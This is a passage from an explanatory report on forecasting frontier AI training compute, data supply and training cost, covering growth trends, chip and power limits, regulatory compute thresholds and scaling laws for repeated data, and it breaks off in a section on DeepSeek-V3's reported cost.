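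Villalobos and colleagues checked whether the gap could be chance by simulating 10,000 datasets with steady growth and random scatter. For all models together, they put the probability of a gap this wide at around 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 simulations to measure directly. For language models alone it was 2%, which is weaker evidence but still suggests a real cause. They favour two explanations. Beyond about 20 billion parameters, developers had to split a model across several machines, and once they had done that engineering work, they had reason to build much larger models. Teams that wanted to beat GPT-3 also tended to build something at least as big.

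They warned that dividing a small sample by both date and size risks overfitting, and expected the gap to close within a couple of years. It closed in 2023 with the release of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Yi.

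## Projecting training compute

A projection needs a starting point as well as a growth rate. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is uncertain because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. A newer candidate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which used nearly an octillion calculations, or 10²⁷ FLOP, according to New York Times figures quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. OpenAI says the model came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

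The number of chips gives a rough check. One of the NVIDIA Blackwell chips that OpenAI used can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Assuming 90 days of training at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A longer run or a faster number format would raise this, so 10²⁷ is plausible. (PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which can't be right. Each rack holds 72 chips, and 7.2 million Blackwells would nearly match the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.)

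The table projects the largest training run in July 2030 from each starting point, taking GPT-6 Astra as 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Growth per year | Starting from Grok 4 | Starting from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 6.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 4× | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 5× | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 4.8 × 10²⁹ |

The highest projection is 23 times the lowest. Most of the spread comes from the growth rate, but the starting point alone changes the projection by a factor of two to three. GPT-6 Astra came 14 months after Grok 4 and used only about twice as much compute. If compute had grown 5× a year, the largest run would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or another developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it. Starting from a fitted line instead of a single model would normally help, but there are few good estimates for closed models released after early 2025.

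### Chips, speed and time

Training compute can grow only through more chips, faster chips, longer runs or better utilisation. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra illustrate the first two. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. By that count, GPT-6 Astra used four times as many chips. Each was also about 7.5 times as fast, since an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 and a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

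4 × 7.5 = 30

Compute rose about 48-fold between the two models. Faster chips contributed more to this than extra chips did, and the remaining factor of 1.6 must have come from a longer run, better utilisation or lower-precision arithmetic. The total increase equals growth of 3.0× a year over three and a half years, well below the 5× a year trend for the industry's largest language models.

Longer training runs have steadily contributed to compute growth across the industry. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models and found that training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. If compute grows 5× a year, the remaining factor of 3.6 has to come from more and faster chips. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs would then account for 21% of the growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer training, which would require run length to grow about 1.7×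 a year.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than 3.6× a year. The computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, including the gains from faster chips. The installed stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge like the one in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025. But if sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

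### What can close the gap

Chip supply sets the pace only if the largest run uses a constant fraction of the world's chips in the same way each year. Written out in full:

compute in the largest run = world capacity × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × run length × gain from lower precision

If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5× a year and training compute grows 5×, the product of the other four factors must double every year, and each of those factors has a limit.

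The developer's share of the world's AI compute has the most obvious room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone at 10–15%. Including the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total is probably still under half. The rest goes to cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as social media recommendation systems.

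OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If the two companies together held 20% of the world's compute, and theirs grew 4× a year while the world's grew 3×, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. If theirs grew 5× a year and the world's 2.5×, they would reach 80% in two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

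A developer can also devote a larger share of its chips to one run. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwells equal about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the remaining chips have other uses. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes the experiments it uses to plan large runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible."

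Longer runs have less to offer, because waiting has a value. A team that starts later can buy better chips and use better training methods. Epoch AI's central estimates are that hardware gives 1.35× more computing per dollar each year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by 3× a year. A day of training therefore becomes 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 times as productive with each year that the start is delayed. For a fixed finishing date, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to:

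T × 4.05^(−T)

A training run gets the most done by a given date when its length is T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would get less done by that date than a shorter one that started later. The best length would be under six months if methods improved 6× a year, and about a year if they improved only 2×. Epoch AI expects the trend in run length to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend, which grows 1.4× a year, has already reached about 7.5 months, so run length can grow only 15% more before it reaches 8.6 months.

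Developers can also speed up training by lowering numerical precision, but only a few times. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles a chip's speed, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely this way in 2024. Blackwell chips can also work in 4 bits, which doubles the peak speed again, if training stays stable. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and halving the bits again would leave four. FLOP counts don't reflect this loss of precision, since a 4-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one.

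The limits below are generous, and the last column shows how long each factor could cover the yearly doubling by itself.

| Factor | Recent level | Assumed limit | Gain left | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of world capacity | 10–15% | 40% | about 3× | 1.6 |
| Run's share of the developer's chips | 14% | 50% | 3.5× | 1.8 |
| Run length | 7.5 months | 8.6 months | 1.15× | 0.2 |
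| Number format | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2× | 1.0 |

Together these would sustain 5× growth for about four and a half years, into 2031. One training run would then use a fifth of the world's chips, which is close to a worst case. Companies also need chips to serve the customers whose payments fund the next cluster. A slowdown before 2030 therefore seems more likely than not, unless chip production accelerates. Growth needn't stop, though, because even with flat spending, developers would keep adding chips and each new generation would be faster.

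### How large a run could be by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by 2030, regardless of whether anyone would pay for it.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread across US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³¹ |
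| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the delay in each step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4. Power was the tightest limit. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a larger run would require linking sites in several regions. For chips, the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and production of the fast memory. The ranges are too wide to rely much on the central figure alone, though it matches the 4× row of the table above if the projection starts from GPT-6 Astra.

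Construction has so far kept up with the study's assumptions about power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's Memphis site had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment in August 2026 and will have about 1,500 early in 2027. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do over 225 runs of that size each month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would provide 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew 4× a year from Grok 4, a run would require 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, so Fairwater alone would almost be enough if it did nothing else.

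The largest single site is growing more slowly than training runs, though. The largest now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, a growth rate of 2.2× a year. If training compute keeps growing faster than that, developers will eventually have to run several sites together, which means moving large amounts of data between them.

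A forecaster can also build a projection from a company's power plans. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, and Epoch AI takes 12 as an example. Suppose that a quarter of this, 3 gigawatts, goes to one run. Colossus 2 has about 1.18 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. For 90 days at 40% utilisation:

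3 × 1.18 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The resulting model might come out in mid-2028, and its training compute would fall between the 3× and 4× projections from Grok 4. If training compute then grew 2.5× a year, in line with world chip capacity, it would reach 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. The weakest input is the assumption that a quarter of the power goes to a single run, since no developer publishes that share. Some of OpenAI's power probably goes to cooling, which would lower the estimate.

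### Lead times

Even if enough power and chips could be available by 2030, investors may not commit the money in time. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Renting a few hundred chips takes almost no time, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. The lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

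On this view, investors also won't fund a thousandfold increase all at once. They fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Extrapolating OpenAI's 2.2× annual growth in compute spending gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and adding the lead times moved that date to about 2035.

Most of that five-year delay arises only if the steps happen one after another. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time for a single project would grow by less than two years. Developers can overlap projects by applying for permits early, opening sites in phases and ordering the next generation of chips before the previous model has brought in any revenue. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges these possibilities, and says each tenfold increase might add only four months to the lead time.

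The first year of evidence does not fit the argument well. The argument implied that growth in developers' total compute would slow first, while training runs might grow 5× a year for another one to two years by taking a larger share of that compute. But OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and the largest known run only doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4. A year is short compared with the lead times in question, though, and the projects started in 2026 should take the longest.

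### The limit that depth imposes

Depth barely affects how much compute a run needs, but it does limit how fast the run can finish. The blocks have to run one after another, in both the forward and the backward pass. More chips can share the work within a block, but they can't remove this wait. Training steps also have to happen in order, since each starts from the weights that the last one produced. This gives:

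minimum training time = (tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × blocks × minimum time per block

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month training runs and found that above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips begin to spend significantly more time waiting for data, which lowers utilisation. A larger run needs more chips per step to finish on schedule, so each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, the delays make a three-month run infeasible even at low utilisation. If training compute grows 5× a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it will reach the lower threshold in early 2028 and the upper one in 2032.

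Their baseline assumes that models become deeper as they become larger. A simplified example shows why this matters. It assumes a batch of 100 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's maximum, and a block that needs at least 100 microseconds for its forward and backward passes together. It also assumes a standard transformer, 20 training tokens per parameter and a 90-day run.

| Assumption about depth | Blocks in the largest possible model | Largest possible run |
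|---|---|---|
| Stays at Llama 3.1 405B's level | 126 | 1.1 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Grows in proportion to width | about 1,180 | 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

In the second row, depth grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, because parameters are proportional to blocks × width². The model ends up with 9.3 times as many blocks, so there is time for 9.3 times fewer tokens. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the model has to be 9.3 times smaller as well, and compute falls by the square, a factor of about 87. (The 100 microseconds is a guess, so the ratio between the rows is more informative than either ceiling.)

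Block counts since 2020 look much more like the first row, with no clear upward trend. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that shallower, wider models or larger batches would permit much larger runs, although averaging over more tokens eventually adds little to each step. If developers keep depth roughly where it is, the upper threshold probably won't limit training runs for a long time. Looped models would bring it closer, because each pass through the loop adds blocks to the sequence. The lower threshold is a more immediate concern because it depends on how fast chips can exchange data as well as on depth.

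### How many models will pass a threshold

Regulators need to forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold, as well as the size of the largest, because the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects these numbers in two stages. It first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then estimates the compute of the other models by drawing as many as developers are expected to publish from a distribution, based on data since 2010, of how models' compute compares with the largest of their time.

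The first model they estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. The number of models above the compute threshold still grows sixfold in three years, because smaller developers keep reaching a fixed threshold long after the leaders have passed it. In the median scenario the number doubles every year, so a regulator would have to oversee far more models or keep raising the threshold. To keep it at a constant distance from the frontier, the regulator would have to raise it as fast as frontier compute grows.

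These projections cover only notable models and count a base model and its later versions once. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one model, so a law that treated them separately would cover more models than projected. The projections leave out the most models far below the frontier. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. The projections could also be too high, because the median scenario assumes that the compute used for the largest training runs grows 4.6× a year until 2030, which looks high after GPT-6 Astra.

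Outsiders also can't always tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. A regulator with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to ask the developer whether the model exceeds it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, is the easiest to check. Extended from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, it implies a training run of about 4 × 10³² FLOP by September 2026. The actual figure for GPT-6 Astra is over 400,000 times lower. OpenAI was describing past growth and argued only that the trend might well continue in the short term, so the error lies mainly with anyone who extended it for a decade.

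Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in January 2022 that the trend could not last because of the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. They were right about the 3.4-month doubling, although it had already ended. But the limits they described did not stop growth. Compute rose more than 1,000-fold, or 4.2× a year, from Megatron-Turing, the largest language model when they wrote, to GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters can be right that a growth rate is unsustainable and still know little about the rate that will replace it.

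The next apparent break came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Some commentators concluded that scaling was over. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) instead attributed the drop to how OpenAI split compute between pretraining, the main training on text, and post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning.

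Before late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a model could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Post-training took only about 1% of the compute budget, so tripling it would add little to the total, and OpenAI concentrated on scaling that stage. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had ready, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

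This explanation implied that the pause would be short. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, after which a further tripling would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was its largest run confirms this prediction.

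That prediction was fairly safe, because it gave no date or amount and OpenAI's chip purchases already pointed the same way. In Transformer, Josh You made the more specific forecast that there would be no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. OpenAI had only about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and such a run would need at least 200,000. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 with half as many chips, because they were newer and faster. If that figure includes post-training, the pretraining run was smaller still. The forecast therefore still holds for OpenAI, though narrowly.

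The next test of the trend will be the model that follows GPT-6 Astra. According to PC Gamer, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there are plans to bring 400,000 chips online for it. If OpenAI used all of them for a run of the same length, training compute would quadruple to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be growth of at least 5× a year if the model came out by July 2027, but 3× a year if it came out in December 2027.

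## Checking whether there is enough data

Every projection of training compute is also a projection of how much data developers will need. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D ÷ 20. The compute rule C ≈ 6 × N × D then becomes C ≈ 6 × D² ÷ 20, and solving for D gives:

D ≈ √(20 × C ÷ 6)

A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a plausible size for 2028, would need 258 trillion tokens and 13 trillion parameters. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would need 816 trillion tokens. The largest text dataset for which a developer has published a token count is Qwen3's, at 36 trillion. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4× a year, the number of tokens only has to double.

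Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens than standard models for the same compute. N counts only active parameters here, but the inactive experts also store some of what the model learns. Having few active parameters therefore does less harm, so the best split of a compute budget shifts towards fewer active parameters and more tokens. One independent forecaster estimated the best ratios in 2026 from published experiments: 40 tokens per parameter for a standard model, 120 per active parameter for a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and 240 for a model with thirty times as many.

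| Tokens per active parameter | 10²⁷ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 trillion | 258 trillion | 816 trillion |
| 40 | 82 trillion | 365 trillion | 1,155 trillion |
| 120 | 141 trillion | 632 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| 240 | 200 trillion | 894 trillion | 2,828 trillion |

### How much usable text exists

The most widely quoted estimate of the data stock comes from Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which the team revised heavily in 2024. The revised version starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. It assumes about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each. At roughly four bytes per token:

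250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Epoch AI then removed text too poor to train on and increased the total to account for training on the rest several times. Its resulting estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

That figure of 300 trillion tokens includes repeats. Epoch AI says that repetition multiplies the stock by 2 to 5, so there are only 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. Qwen3's dataset is already between a quarter and 60% of that size, though some of its text may be synthetic.

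Developers who want a model to be strong in one language have less data to train it on. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If its share of tokens is the same, the indexed web has about 6 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering.

### When demand would reach the stock

Epoch AI projected demand in two ways and combined the results. One projection extends the past growth of datasets, and the other converts projected compute into tokens with the formula above. The combined forecast gives an 80% chance that developers will be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. At the Chinchilla ratio, Epoch AI calculated that the stock would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which it expected in 2028. (The formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ for exactly 300 trillion tokens. The higher figure corresponds to about 410 trillion,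 well inside the interval.)

The stock estimate is vague, but it gives a range of only six years because compute grows so fast. The top of the stock interval is ten times the bottom, which makes the largest possible run a hundred times larger. At 4× a year, compute grows a hundredfold in 3.3 years. Even a large error in the stock therefore moves the date by only a year or two.

Compute has grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected, which pushes back the date when data would run out. If compute grew 4× a year from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2029. Mixture-of-experts models bring the date forward again, because at 120 tokens per active parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for only 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute would reach that level around October 2027 at the same growth rate.

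Overtraining, or using more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, would also use up the stock sooner. Epoch AI modelled developers' revenues and running costs and found that a ratio up to 100 times Chinchilla's could maximise profit. It projected that developers would use the whole stock by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold, and by 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. There is no public sign that the 2025 scenario happened. Developers overtrain only small models by more than a hundredfold, and these need far less text in total.

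Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress at once, because developers could keep adding parameters. Epoch AI estimated that this could bring gains equal to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before levelling off. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a similar result. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the penalty for limited size is 0.0125 and the penalty for limited data is 0.0105. An infinitely large model would remove the size penalty, cutting the total penalty by a little over half. Scaling parameters and data together would take about 80 times the compute to achieve the same reduction.

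### The forecast that text would run out before 2026

In the 2022 version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024. They estimated the number of words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code. They assumed that these sources would make up 30–50% of a good training set, as in the datasets of the time, and scaled up to 9 trillion words, or about 12 trillion tokens. The estimate therefore included web text only in proportion to the supply of books, papers and code.

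In 2023, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which removed the reason for that cap. Epoch AI says this raised its estimate of the stock fivefold, and allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

The old forecast was nearly right about demand but underestimated the supply of text. Llama 3 reached 15 trillion tokens of training data in April 2024, within months of the predicted date. A year later, Qwen3 passed the top of the estimated supply range, 17 trillion words or about 23 trillion tokens, because developers had found usable text that the estimate left out. Villalobos and colleagues had listed this possibility as a limitation of their method. Their estimate for text of all qualities was much larger, and they expected that text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

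The revised forecast can't be scored yet because its range, 2026 to 2032, has only just begun. It also has less independent support than its frequent repetition suggests. Data Stewards quotes the range from Stanford's latest AI Index, and Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, repeats it and credits Epoch AI. Neither adds a new estimate of the stock.

### What a repeated token is worth

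The allowance for repetition rests mainly on Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. One of the largest made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after a single pass over 178 billion. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

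effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r ÷ 15)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and e is about 2.718. Four passes over the same text are equivalent to 3.7 times U fresh tokens, and sixteen are equivalent to 10.5 times U. The equivalent amount of fresh text never exceeds 16 times U, however many passes a developer makes.

Extra passes can make a real model worse because it begins to memorise the text, but in this formula they can stop helping but never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to r × N ÷ U, so it rises with extra passes and larger models and falls with more distinct text. They tested their full formula by training the model each approach recommended for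 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

When text was scarce, the best choice here was to train a much larger model with fewer passes over the data. This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who advised increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters.

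In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured, for each model size, how much fresh text would have given the same loss as the repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Among models trained on the same billion tokens, the average repeated token over four passes was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for the smallest model compared (59 million parameters) and 0.59 for the largest (1 billion). Four passes were therefore worth between 2.8 and 3.4 passes of fresh text, less than the 3.7 from the older formula. The top of Epoch AI's range, a fivefold gain from repeating data, looks optimistic.

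Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerated less repetition when the corpus stayed fixed: the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply a single limit of four passes to every future run.

These experiments also suggest a ceiling on useful compute. For a fixed corpus, loss stopped improving after five or six passes, with about 16 to 19 tokens seen per parameter. If the same held for 100 trillion distinct tokens, the largest worthwhile run would make 5.5 passes with about 31 trillion parameters:

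6 × 31 trillion × 550 trillion ≈ 10²⁹ FLOP

This extends the result to a corpus 100,000 times larger, so it's only an illustration. Better training methods would also raise the ceiling. Lovelace and colleagues used ten times the usual weight decay and cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which discourages memorising.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. They combined strong weight decay with ensembles of separately trained models, like those of the ImageNet teams, and estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but they kept 83% of the improvement by training one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight.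 If the gain held for the largest runs, it would matter more than any plausible error in the stock estimate, but that is still an extrapolation from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

### Synthetic text, images and private data

Developers already use synthetic text in bulk, and it makes up nearly half of K2-Horizon's main corpus. In 2024 Epoch AI considered it reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where software can often check the answers. The main worry is model collapse, in which rare material disappears and the text drifts towards the average as each generation of models learns from the output of the last. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024, but their result concerns indiscriminate use of synthetic text. Rewording human text, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2, keeps the synthetic text close to the original.

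Unlabelled synthetic text is harder to avoid. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT came out show signs of AI writing. The supply of new human text may therefore grow much more slowly than the web itself.

Images and video could add a lot of tokens. Epoch AI counts an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. The 2022 paper's median estimate is 4.4 trillion images online, or about 130 trillion tokens. (Its printed interval, 8.1 to 23 trillion images, doesn't contain the median, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.) The Decoder, summarising Epoch AI's later study of scaling to 2030, reports that images, video and audio could triple the supply of data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that finding enough data may be challenging but that synthetic and multimodal data should make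 it possible. Neither the 130 trillion figure nor the tripling shows that a token of video teaches a language model as much as a token of text. Google's experiment with 100 billion image-text pairs gives reason for doubt, because ten times the data barely improved standard benchmarks.

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues thought that a single company such as Google could probably obtain about 100 trillion words of private text, and all the large technology companies together about ten times that. Epoch AI doubts that developers will use private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because the messages are split among competing companies.

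Developers can also buy text. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that AI companies have been ordering used books in batches of 1,000 to a million. At 100,000 words each, a million books come to about 130 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Qwen3's dataset. Books may be worth buying for their quality, but they can't close a gap of hundreds of trillions of tokens. Specialist datasets are also too small to close it, and customers buy them for the expertise they contain. Yao reports that Snorkel AI, which sells data built to experts' rules, tripled its valuation in a year to over $3.5 billion.

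### Moving compute to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model generates most of its own training tokens, so this stage needs little text from the web. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore reduces the demand for text, but less than proportionally, because that demand grows with the square root of pretraining compute. If half of a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, the text needed at the Chinchilla ratio would fall from 258 to 183 trillion tokens, or by 29%. To cut it to a third, reinforcement learning would have to take almost 90% of the compute.

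Developers also need suitable tasks and ways to score the answers, and they may run short of these. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of step-by-step records of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow very fast AI progress but not stop it. Repeating data may also help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when models learn from long worked solutions, several passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set at the same compute. This result applies to fine-tuning on written examples, which is a different stage from reinforcement learning.

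### One projection of the shortfall

The independent forecaster who estimated the mixture-of-experts ratios also projected how far data would fall short. The forecaster assumed 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text, and 240 tokens per active parameter from 2028.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Shortfall | Passes in the proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5× | 2.1 |
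| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15× | 3.9 |

The forecaster makes up for each data shortfall by repeating the data and adding parameters, both by the same factor. In 2031, the model makes 3.9 passes over its data and has 3.9 times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data. This is close to the best model in Lovelace and colleagues' test above, which made three passes instead of ten and had 3.1 times as many parameters. Chai and Xiong's results favour making more passes and keeping the model nearly the same size, so the even split is very uncertain.

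Commenters questioned several assumptions. One argued that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, which would make the shortfall worse. The forecaster expected the ratio to stay fairly stable but offered this mainly as a starting assumption. The same commenter had also disagreed with the forecaster about how many inactive experts the largest models should have. The forecaster replied that designs with many inactive experts need more data and so help less when data is scarce, and the commenter became more open to designs with fewer. If the largest model in 2028 were instead a standard model trained at 40 tokens per parameter, it would need 365 trillion tokens, and the shortfall would shrink from 4.5× to 1.8×.

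The figure of 200 trillion distinct tokens is just as uncertain. One commenter pointed out that the leading companies may have much larger collections, including images, video and code gathered from their users. The companies don't publish the size of those collections or how often they reuse the same data in training, so outsiders could fail to notice when new text runs out.

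## Projecting training cost

Forecasters also estimate what the chips and electricity for a projected training run would cost. Published figures vary widely even for a single model. GPT-4 cost about $40 million if the figure covers the wear on the chips during training, or about $800 million if it covers buying them.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of confusion over what a price covers. In December 2024 DeepSeek-AI reported a training cost of $5.576 million, which it had worked out from its chip-hours and an assumed rent:

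2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

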